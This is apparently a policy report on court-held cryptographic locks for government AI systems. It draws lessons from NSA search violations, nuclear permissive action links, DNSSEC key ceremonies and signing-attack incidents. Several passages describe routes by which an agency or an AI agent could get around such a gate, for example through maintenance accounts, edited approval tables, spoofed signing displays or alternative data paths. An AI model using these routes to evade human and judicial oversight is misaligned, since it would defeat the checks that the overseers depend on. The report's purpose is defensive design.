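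Analysts also broke the rule in manual searches. Over five days in April 2008, 31 of them searched with 2,373 foreign numbers that NSA had not approved, without knowing that they were searching the court-controlled records. NSA gave them more training and changed the search tool so that analysts had to switch on access to these records and acknowledge that they were doing so. One analyst who had not installed the new version searched with five unapproved numbers. Two others then used 280 more between December 2008 and January 2009, apparently with the change in place. The new screen showed analysts that they were searching these records, but the tool did not check the numbers they typed against the approved ones, so it did not block unapproved searches.

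An audit found that three more analysts had used 14 unapproved numbers. According to the U.S. government's *Notice of Compliance Incidents* (2009), each analyst had a two-screen computer with access to both the court-controlled records and similar records outside the court's rules, and thought they were searching the second set.

The same notice describes a more serious problem, which NSA engineers discovered on 18 February 2009. One of the agency's analytical tools had been searching the records since May 2006 without checking whether the phone numbers were approved. Other programs usually started this tool in the background. It showed analysts how many calls and contacts a number had and the dates of the first and last calls, but not whom the person had called. It combined results from several databases into one summary, so even analysts without permission to use the court-controlled records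 received information from them.

This tool is the closest parallel to an AI agent in the NSA case. It searched those records as one step in a larger task, without an analyst choosing to, because an engineer had included the database among its sources almost three years earlier. Auditors have to know that a background program exists before they can examine it, and NSA's auditors missed this one because they mostly checked what analysts did, either with spot checks or by looking at a single day's searches.

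### What the February block did

NSA had been working on a real block since mid-January, and installed it on 20 February 2009 under the name Emphatic Access Restriction. It kept every automated program out of the main store of records and blocked manual searches for any number that NSA had not marked as approved. The agency also withdrew the digital certificate that had given the background tool access to the records.

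In this report's terms the restriction was a gate, but it looked up each number in a table that NSA maintained instead of checking a signature, and the table contained errors. In its review of 25 June 2009, NSA (2009) found that staff had marked about 3,000 American numbers as approved without the lawyers' review that the court required. About 600 of these came from earlier tips to the FBI and CIA, which NSA had loaded to give the programme a quick start. About 1,000 others got in through a mistake during a bulk upload in December 2008, which the agency corrected six days later.

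NSA had removed all these approvals by the time it installed the restriction, but the restriction would have accepted any that were still in the table. If every entry had needed a judge's signature, a clerk who uploaded the wrong file could still have added 1,000 entries, but the gate would have rejected them all because they lacked valid signatures.

The restriction did end one practice that training had not changed. NSA had read the written rule generously: once it approved one number or address, it treated any others it believed belonged to the same person as approved too. It had mentioned this practice to the court, but had never fully described it or obtained a ruling on it. The new software required separate approval for each number, so the practice stopped for manual searches of the main store as soon as the software was running.

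### Why the judge wanted more than software

The government told the court that the restriction was enough and the judge need not do anything further. Walton disagreed because NSA had not finished examining its own systems, and he saw little reason to think that the problem found on 18 February would be the last. The agency itself had said that, as recently as August 2006, no single person understood the whole system. Walton also pointed out that the earlier change to the search tool had failed to prevent hundreds of violations.

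Walton cited another example from a separate NSA case before a different judge. The agency had told the court that filters kept it from collecting too much. At one site the filter had not worked since the equipment went live on 30 July 2008, and NSA did not discover this until January 2009. Walton wrote that the court could not treat new technology as proof that NSA had solved a problem. He wanted a sworn statement that the agency had tested each remedy and shown that it worked.

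His order let the NSA keep collecting the records but prohibited most access to them. Except for technical staff who maintained the data or tested the safeguards, anyone who wanted to search the records had to ask the court's permission each time. The government had to name the number and state the facts behind its suspicion.

The one exception allowed the government to search first if it decided that it needed immediate access to protect against an imminent threat to human life. It then had to notify the court in writing by 5 p.m. on the next business day and describe the threat. After a search at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the court might hear nothing for 71 hours. Because of the exception, NSA also had to keep the technical ability to open the records by itself.

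For six months, an outside judge decided on ordinary searches and software blocked unapproved numbers. Neither case comes closer to the lock in the running example. But Walton held no key, and the software checked NSA's table rather than his signature. If an official had marked a number as approved without asking him, the search would have run, and he would have depended on NSA's auditors to tell him.

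There is no sign that this happened. The court approved its first batch of numbers on 17 March 2009, and NSA reported in June that its audits of authorised staff since then had found no further violations. That is encouraging after thousands of improper searches, but the audits were NSA's own and covered about three months. It is also impossible to tell which change was responsible, because within a few weeks NSA installed the restriction, lost the power to approve numbers, sharply reduced the searching and came under intense scrutiny from a judge who no longer believed its reports.

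The June review covered 248 parts of the system, checked them against 93 requirements and identified nine new areas of concern. Three of them would matter for any gate:

- One database of call details stood outside the Emphatic Access Restriction. NSA's own oversight office had not known of its existence until January 2009. Later audits found no improper searches in it.
- Software developers had searched the records 20 times while testing a new tool. They didn't realise it, because the same people maintained the live system and their accounts still had access.
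- About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could open the results of NSA's searches in a shared database. NSA had removed the link to it in the summer of 2008, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in until June 2009.

Like an agent's memory of an earlier search, the shared database was out of reach of any gate in front of the original records.

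### Approval returns to the agency

NSA regained its power to approve numbers in September 2009. According to *DNI Clapper Declassifies Intelligence* (2013), a statement from the US Director of National Intelligence, the court lifted the case-by-case requirement after NSA finished its review and reported its technical fixes, new training and oversight procedures. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) renewed the programme on 3 September. Homan and Kincaid (2014) note that in the same month NSA told the court about several more cases in which it had mishandled data.

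The rules that followed still left a way around the approval. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* (2009) of 30 October let technical staff search the records for maintenance without an approved number, although it limited how they could share the results. Repairing a database may require looking inside it. A lock on an AI system would also need accounts that can bypass it for maintenance, and an agent or an official could use them to act without the judge's approval.

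By 2013, the head or deputy head of one NSA analysis centre, or one of 20 specially authorised coordinators, approved each number. In its *Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013), the court described reviewing 30-day reports on how the agency had applied the standard. A judge can learn from such reports that the NSA's approvals have become careless, but only after the searches have taken place.

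In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's disclosures, the president directed NSA to submit search terms to the court for approval. He also limited analysts to two steps from an approved number, which in the example above reduces the maximum from 65,640 people to 1,640. NSA's inspector general reports that the agency had made both changes by February. He relied mainly on interviews and documents and did not test the controls for this review, although his office had tested some of them in earlier years.

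The president wanted a third change, which required a new law. The phone companies would keep the records, run each court-approved search themselves and give NSA only the results. The bulk programme ended on 28 November 2015, when Congress's replacement took effect. Of all the arrangements, the third change would have restricted the agency most, because an NSA engineer who marked an unapproved number as approved in the agency's own table would still have had no records to search.

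Like NSA, the FBI has broken its search rules by accident. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General, which investigates the US Justice Department and its agencies, has described a large number of improper searches that the FBI made over several years in data collected under Section 702. The FBI, too, tried several remedies.

### A code inside the weapon

Only the president has the legal authority to launch US nuclear weapons. In August 1945, President Truman learned that the military planned to drop a third atomic bomb and told its leaders not to use another without his explicit approval (Kos and Gibbons, *A Sobering Duty*, 2025). By the early 1960s, the United States had placed many nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them with allied forces. A permissive action link is a lock in a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code.

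President Kennedy ordered these locks in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), which covered all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces. A week earlier, his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four possible aims, from easiest to hardest. A lock might stop one mentally ill individual, satisfy the legal and political need for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission in a crisis or battle, or make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it.

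Wiesner thought that existing safeguards at least partly protected against a lone individual. The equipment available in 1962 would improve on them and deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because a thief with enough time could work around the lock. Full protection would require a weapon that destroyed itself when somebody tampered with it, and Wiesner recommended research on the idea.

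Larger bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number to open. As a stopgap, some other weapons would get a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, and the plugs would go into safes that could destroy them. The designers had no suitable hardware yet for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough to use near the front line.

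How much control a lock gave depended on who held the codes, and Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold them. In a crisis, headquarters could release a code to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make the weapon as ready for use as it was before the lock was fitted. A weapon's lock therefore restrained the people below whoever held its code. In War on the Rocks' account, US nuclear controls concentrate on preventing use before the president has authorised it and do not restrain the president.

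The armed forces resisted the locks for years. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has studied the locks, explains in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that the Pentagon worried a fault or a failed procedure could make weapons unusable in a war. The same objection is made to a gate that fails closed. According to Bellovin, the Pentagon eventually accepted the locks because it already wanted to keep short-range weapons near the West German border, and the locks made this less risky. An invading army might capture weapons there in the first days of a war, or a desperate junior officer might fire one without permission.

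Later designs came much closer to Wiesner's self-destructing weapon. Some early electromechanical locks used four-digit codes. At one attempt every ten seconds, a thief could try all 10,000 in about 28 hours. Newer locks take six or twelve digits, but their main protection is that too many wrong codes, or an attempt to bypass the lock, will disable the weapon until specialists at the weapons plant rebuild it. Designers also buried the lock deep inside the weapon and gave it a protective skin, similar to the enclosures proposed for AI chips.

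Deployment was slow, even with the president's support. Wiesner expected that a crash programme could fit locks to every weapon in the plan by August 1964. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) put the work ahead of almost everything else. Yet in 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, discovered that many short-range weapons still had no such lock, and the military needed about two more years to finish. In 1981 roughly half of the US nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks, the type Wiesner had proposed as a stopgap. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full change to new AI chips would take about four to eight years, which looks optimistic by comparison for hardware that its main user does not want.

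### Eight zeros

Kennedy's order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that officials put off deciding on locks for those missiles until they had considered a report on whether the idea was feasible. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, later remembered making sure that the missiles got locks.

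Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, told McNamara in January 2004 that the locks had existed but everybody knew the combination. McNamara said he was shocked and outraged. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair wrote that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the code to 00000000. His crew's checklist included making sure that nobody had accidentally dialled anything else. According to Blair, the command did this because it feared a delayed launch order more than an unauthorised launch.

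In January 2014 the military denied the story to Congress. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) quotes the military's statement that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile. Read narrowly, this could be true even if Blair is right, since nobody ever enabled one for a wartime launch. But if the military meant that crews never had such a code ready, the statement conflicts with the Air Force's own documents.

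Blair (2015) answered with the Minuteman technical manual of June 1973, which includes a panel with eight code wheels that crews were to keep at 00000000 under normal conditions. Crews might still have had to dial in a real code before launching, but Blair found no such step in the checklist, only an instruction to turn a switch that sent whatever code the wheels showed. By the March 1978 edition, the checklist required crews to enter an unlock code first.

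He also quotes the Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which describes a project to remove the code from the launch centres so that crews could no longer launch independently. Afterwards, crews received the code only as part of a launch order. This passage is stronger evidence than the photograph of the zeros. Before the change, the crews whom the lock was supposed to restrain already had the code, so a random eight-digit code on the same panel would not have protected the missiles any better.

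The command's history attributes the change to staffing, although Blair linked it in 2004 to an article he had written in 1977 about terrorists seizing missiles. The command wanted one member of each two-person crew to be able to sleep on duty, which, Blair explains, would make up for a smaller workforce. But the rules required two people to watch each other whenever they were near nuclear weapons, so the command replaced some of that human check with a code from outside. An agency that hands its officials' work to AI agents would lose human checks in a similar way, and would have a similar reason to accept a technical one.

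Bellovin objected to Blair's story for a different reason, arguing that Blair confused permissive action links with controls on the missile that carries the warhead. A permissive action link is inside the weapon and goes wherever the weapon goes. A launch control stops the crew from firing the missile, but it would stay in the silo if thieves removed the warhead. Bellovin also thinks permissive action links were meant to deal with capture by outsiders, not with American launch officers. He still called the eight zeros unsurprising, given how much the Pentagon worried about locks that might prevent a launch.

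Bellovin is right on this point, so the story is not evidence that anyone set the locks on weapons in Europe to zero. But the launch control is the more relevant of the two devices for a lock on a government agency, because it was meant to stop an organisation's own staff from acting without orders. It did not stop them while the code was kept in the launch centre.

### Who could open each lock

The two cases differ most in who gave consent and who could get past the lock without it.

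| Lock | Whose consent it required | Who could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone records, 2006 to February 2009 | NSA's own approvers | Any analyst with access, and several programs |
| Telephone records, March to September 2009 | The court, except in emergencies | NSA staff who could edit the table of approved numbers or change the software |
| Permissive action links | The commander holding the code, under the president's authority | A thief able to defeat the weapon's tamper protection |
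| Minuteman launch control before 1977 | Higher command, through a launch order | The launch crew |
| Minuteman launch control after 1977 | Higher command, through a launch order containing the code | Nobody in the launch centre without bypassing the equipment |

For a time, the telephone database had an independent approver but only a weak lock. Modern permissive action links are strong locks, but the executive controls both the codes and the weapons. Neither case combined an independent approver with a strong lock, so we can't learn from either whether an executive would accept a hardware lock whose key a court held. The nuclear case gives some reason to doubt that one would, because the military took years to accept locks controlled by its own chain of command, and a court would be a less welcome keyholder than a president.

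The change to the Minuteman panel supports one part of the argument for key withholding, because the lock became a real barrier only when the code was no longer kept in the building. The president's 2014 plan to leave the telephone records with the phone companies rested on the same idea.

### What an AI agent would change

Almost all the known failures in the NSA case were mistakes. NSA said that the three reports it released in 2016 had found no intentional violations of the law. If there were any, the released documents might not reveal them, since NSA supplied most of the information in them. If NSA's statement is correct, the case shows how well a software block works when analysts are confused or programs are forgotten, but not whether it would stop an agency head who wanted to get around it.

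An AI agent could also be harder to contain than NSA's background tool. The tool did not look for another route after the agency shut it out, but an agent might. NSA found so many gaps in its own systems that an agent would probably have many routes to try.

Speed is another difference. The 31 analysts made unapproved searches with 2,373 numbers over five days, or about 475 a day. An AI agent could make as many searches in minutes. In 2009 and 2014 the court was approving numbers for analysts working at human speed, so its experience is little guide to how a judge would cope with thousands of requests from machines.

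Nuclear weapons are less similar to the running example. A weapon is a single object, so disabling it keeps a thief from detonating it, but disabling a server does not protect a readable backup of its records. People would also notice a nuclear explosion, while an unapproved search can remain unknown for years, as the searches from 2006 to 2009 did. Nobody has set off an American weapon without permission, but the public does not know how many people have tried, so the absence of unauthorized detonations does not show how much the locks contributed.

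## Keeping the keys in an independent body

The Minuteman lock restrained launch crews only once the code was no longer kept in their launch centres. Similarly, a lock on a government AI system needs somebody outside the agency to hold the signing key, produce signatures on time and protect the key from theft for decades. The best-documented organisation that does this guards the root key of the internet's domain name system.

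### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System turns a name such as example.org into a computer's numerical address. Digital signatures let other computers check that nobody has altered the answer on the way. The signatures form a chain that starts with the root key, which Public Technical Identifiers looks after under a contract with ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names. The root key is used only to sign the list of keys for the system's top level. The company Verisign signs the everyday records with its own working keys.

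PTI takes the root key out about four times a year, at a ceremony. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) requires at least nine people for a signing:

| Role | What the person controls | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | A guard key needed to open every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Nothing alone; confirms that staff follow the procedure | 2 |
| First safe controller | Combination of the safe with the hardware security modules | 1 |
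| Second safe controller | Combination of the safe with the deposit boxes | 1 |
| Crypto officer | The other key to one deposit box, which holds a smartcard | 3 |
| System administrator | Codes for the door and alarm systems | 1 |

Each of the two sites has seven crypto officers. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires them to come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign. A signing goes roughly as follows:

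1. Before the ceremony, staff write a script of every step. They also hash Verisign's request and confirm the hash with Verisign through a separate channel, such as a telephone call.
2. The controllers open the safes. Each officer opens a deposit box together with the administrator and takes out a smartcard in a sealed bag.
3. Staff start a laptop that runs from a read-only disc, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) describes. Three officers insert their cards one at a time to activate the security module.
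4. Staff load the request. A Verisign representative known to the participants reads the hash aloud, or the software checks that the request follows from the previous one.
5. The module signs the request. Staff switch it off, seal everything in tamper-evident bags and return it to the safes.

Every smartcard has the same PIN, 11223344, which IANA publishes. The protection comes from the cards, the safes and the people watching. The PIN was never meant to keep anyone out, unlike the eight zeros on the Minuteman panel.

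Outsiders can check much of this afterwards. For the ceremony of 12 August 2026 in California, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the annotated script, footage from three cameras, the signing logs and a copy of the laptop's operating system. IANA (2026) also reports a sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions. This is good evidence that an organisation can follow strict rules for many years, but weaker evidence about a government lock, because PTI wants the root key to stay safe, while an agency may want to get around the court.

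### Whether the operator could sign alone

The crypto officers take home only a metal key, while their smartcards stay in PTI's safe. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes, filming themselves as they do it, and make new signatures if the officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire. If both sites are out of reach, staff may create a temporary root key elsewhere and publish it.

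PTI could therefore still physically sign alone, despite the rule that three outsiders must take part. The rule makes it difficult to sign secretly, because drilled boxes and missing footage would be hard to explain. That may be enough for the internet, since the people who run its servers can refuse to trust a new root key, but people whose records are in a state database have no similar way to refuse.

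Commissioners should keep their smartcards themselves, not in the agency's safe, which the agency could drill open. The court's security modules should be in a building the court controls. The agency must also be unable to publish a replacement key that its gate would accept. A court may want stand-in signers for a crisis, but the agency should not be one of them.

### What a court or commission would need

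PTI must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which is far too slow for a kidnapping. A court could use two levels of keys, as the root zone does. The court would keep its root key in a vault and take it out every three months to sign certificates for the working keys that the commissioners use every day. The gate would need only the root public key to check each certificate and then the approval.

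The ceremonies also indicate how many staff a court would need. PTI's rules require at least 14 people in its own trusted roles, 14 crypto officers and 7 holders of recovery key shares. A court might need fewer people for its vault, but it would need more technicians for its daily signing service. Keeping one technician on duty around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If each works 1,600 hours, that requires about 5.5 technicians, or 11 if two must always be present, as PTI requires in its ceremony room. The court also needs a second site with its own equipment, and a budget that the agency and its minister can't cut in response to a refusal.

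Keyholders leave often enough to make replacement routine. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies* shows that between November 2023 and November 2025, PTI replaced five of the 14 crypto officers and two of the seven recovery holders. When a crypto officer leaves, the successor gets a deposit box with a new lock. A departing recovery holder can hand over a share in its sealed bag. This is quick, but the old share stays valid, so its safety depends on the bag having stayed sealed. PTI can instead create a new recovery key and issue new shares, as it did in April 2024, but this requires all seven holders to attend. For a court, new shares are the better choice after a commissioner leaves on bad terms.

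Once a year, PTI also asks every recovery holder to prove that they still have their share. Recovery takes five of the seven shares, so if two are lost, all of the remaining five are needed.

Revoking a root key can be slow. PTI created the newest one in April 2024, and IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* dates its publication to January 2025. It replaced the old key on 11 October 2026, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry. The old key is not due to be revoked until January 2027. ICANN was still assessing reports that the change had affected some systems. In case something went wrong, staff at the August ceremony had signed separate sets of records for going ahead with the change, delaying it and reversing it.

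A court has far fewer machines to update, but it might have to disable a stolen key within minutes. It could withdraw a working key by adding it to a signed list that the gate must fetch regularly. To prepare for the theft of a root key, the court could create a spare, store it at the second site and put its public half in the gate from the start.

### Two custodians under one president

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls while letting investigators with legal authority decrypt them. Each chip had a secret 80-bit key, split into two parts that were useless separately. In February 1994 the attorney general named NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, and a division of the Treasury as the two custodians, so both were in departments that answered to the president.

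Splitting the keys protected people from a thief or corrupt official in one department, but offered little protection against an order from the president, who was in charge of both departments. The custodians also had little to judge, because the attorney general's procedures let them release their parts when investigators certified that they had legal authority. Few people bought Clipper telephones, so nobody learned how the custodians would have behaved under pressure. The custodians of a court's lock should therefore have different superiors and see the judge's order itself.

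Clipper also had a flaw that no custodian could have corrected. Each call carried a data field identifying the chip whose key investigators needed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could replace this field with a false one. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to prevent this, but it had only 65,536 possible values, so a computer could try false fields until one passed. The user then had working encryption that the custodians' keys could not open. Similarly, a government agency that can run its AI system without the gate can ignore its custodians.

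### The election that nobody could count

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members include many of the world's leading cryptographers, had to throw out its election of officers because it could not decrypt the votes. It used a voting system called Helios and required all three trustees to supply their parts of the key, so that no two could secretly decrypt the votes together. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* reports that one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his part.

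NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose Key To Their Own Election Results* gives the dates of the new election as 21 November to 20 December. In that election, any two of the three trustees could decrypt the result. If each trustee has a 2 per cent chance of losing a key, the chance that the result can't be decrypted falls from 5.9 per cent when all three keys are needed to 0.12 per cent when two are enough. But two dishonest trustees could also read the votes.

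Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. IACR (2025) had listed Abdalla as the association's president, with a term ending that year. Nothing suggests that Abdalla did anything improper, but the example shows how easily an organisation in a hurry turns to one of its own leaders, so a court should choose its reserve custodians before it needs them.

The association could ask its members to vote again, but a court has no such remedy if it loses the key to encrypted border records. Losing a signing key does much less damage, because the court can create a new one and sign new approvals. Decryption keys therefore need more spare shares than signing keys. They also need regular tests, since a trustee who hasn't used a key for a year may not know it is missing.

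### A stolen key that should have stopped working

In July 2023 Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had read email belonging to government agencies and other customers. The hackers used a Microsoft signing key from 2016 to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2024 that they had broken into the email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary.

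Several failures made this possible. Microsoft had intended to retire the key in 2021, but its systems still accepted it two years later. The company had replaced such keys by hand but stopped after one replacement contributed to a major outage. The key was also meant only for personal accounts, but a flaw let it sign tokens for business and government email. Microsoft could not determine how the hackers had obtained the key. The State Department, one of the victims, noticed the intrusion in its own access logs.

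A court could similarly be tempted to stop replacing keys if a failed change once blocked urgent searches. The gate itself should therefore enforce the end date of each commissioner's certificate, so that if the court forgets to replace a key, approvals stop and the old key does not stay in use. The gate should also reject a key used outside its purpose, such as a key for approving border searches being used to open call records.

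If the court and the gate keep separate records, comparing them can reveal forged approvals. Suppose the court recorded signing 212 approvals in September, but the gate accepted 213 distinct approvals. The extra one came from someone who had the key or could use it. Comparing the two lists every day would limit how long a thief could go unnoticed, but only if the agency can't delete entries from the gate's list.

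### Signing something other than what the screen shows

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The FBI blamed North Korea. Moving money from the account required several people to sign. The thieves got genuine signatures without stealing the signers' keys, by breaking into Safe, the company whose software Bybit used to prepare transactions, and changing its web page. The signers saw a routine transfer, but their devices received an instruction that gave the thieves control of the account.

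Requiring more signers would have helped little, because they all relied on the same web page. A panel of commissioners who read applications through the agency's portal would have the same weakness. The portal might show a judge a request for the border crossings of person 4471, while the file sent to her signing device covers everyone from 4471 to 4571. She would approve searches on 101 people while believing she had approved one. This could happen even if the agency is honest, because an intruder could change the portal or an AI agent that drafts applications could fill in a field incorrectly.

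### Showing judges what they sign

**A separate display.** The signing device can have its own screen and software that reads the file directly. Bybit's signers had such devices, but these could not show the complicated instruction in a readily understandable form. An approval with a dozen fixed fields is much simpler than a cryptocurrency program, so it is easier for a judge's device to display. The device should not sign an approval if it can't display every field in words, and it must never show the judge a bare hash instead.

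The device can sign its plain description of the approval, such as "border crossings of 101 people, from 4471 to 4571", together with the fields. The gate then generates the description again to check it before accepting the approval. European rules for online payments similarly require that the customer see the amount and recipient, and that the approval code stop working if either changes. The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported in 2024 that payments with strong customer checks had lower fraud rates than others, especially for card payments. This supports the checks as a whole but doesn't isolate the effect of displaying the details. Fraudsters can also persuade customers to approve a payment whose details are displayed correctly.

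A clerk can hash the approval on a separate computer and compare the result with the hash on the judge's device, much as PTI compares hashes with Verisign. The second computer must be independent. In October 2024 the cryptocurrency service Radiant Capital lost about $50 million even though its developers had simulated the transactions first. The simulations looked normal because the developers' computers were infected. Even on clean computers, matching hashes show only that the two files are the same, so the clerk's computer must also read the approval's fields and produce its own summary.

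People also make mistakes when comparing long codes. In an online experiment published in 2016, Sergej Dechand and colleagues showed 1,047 participants pairs of codes, some of which differed slightly. Participants missed about 10 per cent of the altered codes written in the usual letters and digits, but about 3 per cent of those written as sentences. A computer should therefore compare the codes wherever possible, and a person should read only the meaning.

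None of these studies tested judges or surveillance applications. A court could run its own test by occasionally inserting fake applications in which the summary and the fields disagree, and counting how many the judges and clerks catch.

Even if the display is correct, an agency that controls the register of people's numbers could reassign 4471 to someone else after the judge signs, just as it could relabel cars in the number-plate table. The approval should include the woman's name and date of birth, and the court needs its own copy of the register to check them.

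### Who supplies and repairs the court's equipment

Even an independent court must buy its security modules from a supplier. PTI made a new root key in 2023 but abandoned it because the security modules PTI used were nearing the end of their supported life, as Wessels and Arends explain in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*. PTI had to change suppliers and make another key. The IANA policy now covers two makes of security module. A court that bought from two suppliers would be less exposed if one went out of business or came under government pressure, but its staff would have to maintain both kinds of module.

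When a new device arrives, PTI staff compare its serial number and the number on its sealed bag with details that the manufacturer sends separately. This check can reveal that someone swapped the device on the way, but not that the manufacturer or an intelligence agency altered it in the factory. Factory tampering is a greater concern for a court than for PTI, because the agency the court restrains may also be the state's main source of expertise on secure hardware. The court could ask foreign or university laboratories to take apart a few devices from each order.

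Repairs give outsiders another chance to get at the keys. PTI allows maintenance on its security modules only in the ceremony room, with the administrator, a witness and a safe controller present. When it retired four modules in 2026, it destroyed them instead of returning them. A court should do the same, because an engineer who takes a faulty module away might recover a key from it.

The court's technicians will also need security clearance to handle secret applications. If the agency or its ministry grants the clearances, it can refuse any technician it dislikes, leaving the court with people it trusts. A parliamentary committee or a panel of judges could hear appeals against refusals, though either would probably still depend on the executive for background checks.

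British law makes the Judicial Commissioners dependent in this way. Under section 238 of the Investigatory Powers Act, the Secretary of State, after consulting the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, provides them with the staff, premises and equipment the Secretary of State considers necessary. The Treasury must approve the number of staff. This may be harmless while the Commissioners give their decisions in writing, but if they held keys, a minister whose warrants they review would be choosing the devices that produce their signatures.

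## Emergency overrides

Even a well-staffed court will sometimes fail to answer in time. Suppose that at 02:00 on Saturday 3 October, the agency in the running example hears from a credible witness that person 4471 has abducted a child, and the judge doesn't answer her phone. If the gate fails closed, the AI agent can't look up person 4471's car until somebody signs an approval. If it fails open, the agency can search for anyone by disconnecting from the court.

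An emergency override lets the system act before, or without, the normal approval. It differs from failing open because a named official has to declare the emergency and sign for it. The gate can verify the signature but not whether the emergency is real, so an official who is willing to lie can still bypass the independent authority. The design can only limit how much the official gets and how long it takes for someone outside the agency to find out.

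### How the law treats urgent surveillance

When a British minister issues a warrant under the urgent exception to the double lock, section 24 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* requires the minister to tell a Judicial Commissioner, who must approve or refuse it by the end of the third working day after the day of issue. Under section 32, an urgent warrant expires after the fifth working day unless the minister renews it. Weekends don't count towards either limit, so for a warrant issued at 18:00 on Friday 2 October, the Commissioner would have until the end of Wednesday 7 October, 126 hours later.

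If the Commissioner refuses to approve the warrant, it ends and cannot be renewed. Under section 25 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the people carrying out the warrant must stop as soon as they reasonably can. The Commissioner may set conditions on keeping and using the material, or order them to destroy it. But the refusal does not make anything they did earlier unlawful, so an official who overstates an emergency is more likely to lose the material than to have the search ruled unlawful.

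In the United States, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the Attorney General authorise emergency surveillance after deciding that an emergency exists and that the facts would justify a court order. The Attorney General must inform a judge of the surveillance court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge refuses, the government generally can't use the material as evidence and needs Americans' consent to use what it learned about them. There is an exception for threats of death or serious injury. These restrictions apply automatically, whereas in Britain the Commissioner has to impose them.

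British law also provides for unavailable signers. A warrant to intercept a Member of Parliament's communications also needs the Prime Minister's approval. The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* (2024) allows a senior minister, designated in advance, to give that approval if the matter is urgent and the Prime Minister is incapacitated or can't reach secure communications. The Commissioner's check still applies when a minister steps in.

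During the pandemic, the *Investigatory Powers (Temporary Judicial Commissioners and Modification of Time Limits) Regulations 2020* gave Commissioners nine working days instead of three to review an urgent warrant, and let the warrant run for twelve working days instead of five. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner had told the government that the regulations were needed, and they lasted a year. A gate would need a way to accept such a change, and the commissioners should have to sign it, because otherwise a minister could lengthen every override by declaring a larger emergency.

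### How often officials declare an emergency

The latest British figures are in IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025). Equipment interference means hacking into phones and computers. Directed surveillance means covertly watching people when they are not in a home or private vehicle, and intrusive surveillance includes bugging homes and private vehicles. The last two rows leave out the intelligence agencies.

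| Power | Authorisations in 2024 | Urgent | Urgent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted interception | 3,058 | 264 | 8.6% |
| Targeted equipment interference | 3,028 | 565 | 18.7% |
| Directed surveillance | 5,814 | 499 | 8.6% |
| Intrusive surveillance | 203 | 9 | 4.4% |

Commissioners refused one interception warrant and eight equipment interference warrants that year. IPCO does not show how many of the nine were urgent, but even if all of them were, Commissioners refused only about 1 per cent of urgent cases. This low rate could mean that nearly every emergency was real, or that Commissioners hesitate to refuse something that has already happened. Figures on how much urgent material Commissioners ordered agencies to destroy might help to settle this, but IPCO does not give any.

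American figures are less useful because the surveillance court's public totals do not separate emergency authorisations from ordinary applications. The Attorney General does report emergency authorisations, and the court's later decisions on them, to committees of Congress.

British requests for communications data offer better evidence of what happens when labelling a request urgent brings an advantage. The requesting body grades each application and decides the most urgent ones, Priority 1, itself. IPCO aims to decide Priority 2 applications within six working hours, while routine ones can take six working days. Priority 2's share of applications more than doubled between 2019 and April 2024, to 25 per cent, and inspectors found that some bodies were misusing the grade. After IPCO raised this with the police and other bodies, the share fell to 18 per cent by November.

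A Priority 2 grade only moves a request up the queue, and IPCO still has to approve it. An override that also skipped the approval would be more tempting to use.

### Reaching the commissioners faster

The least risky override is a faster version of the normal approval. With an on-call quorum, the duty officer marks the application as urgent and signs it, and the court's server rings all five commissioners at once. Each reads the application on her own signing device, and the gate opens when three have signed. The gate itself stays the same, so the override doesn't create a second way in that someone could abuse.

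Staffing is the difficulty. In October 2024 IPCO cut its Judicial Commissioners from 15 to 13, each working 80 days a year, for a total of 1,040 days. Keeping one commissioner awake and on duty around the clock would take three eight-hour shifts a day, or 1,095 shifts a year. The commissioners would therefore have to take calls at home, and some calls would go unanswered.

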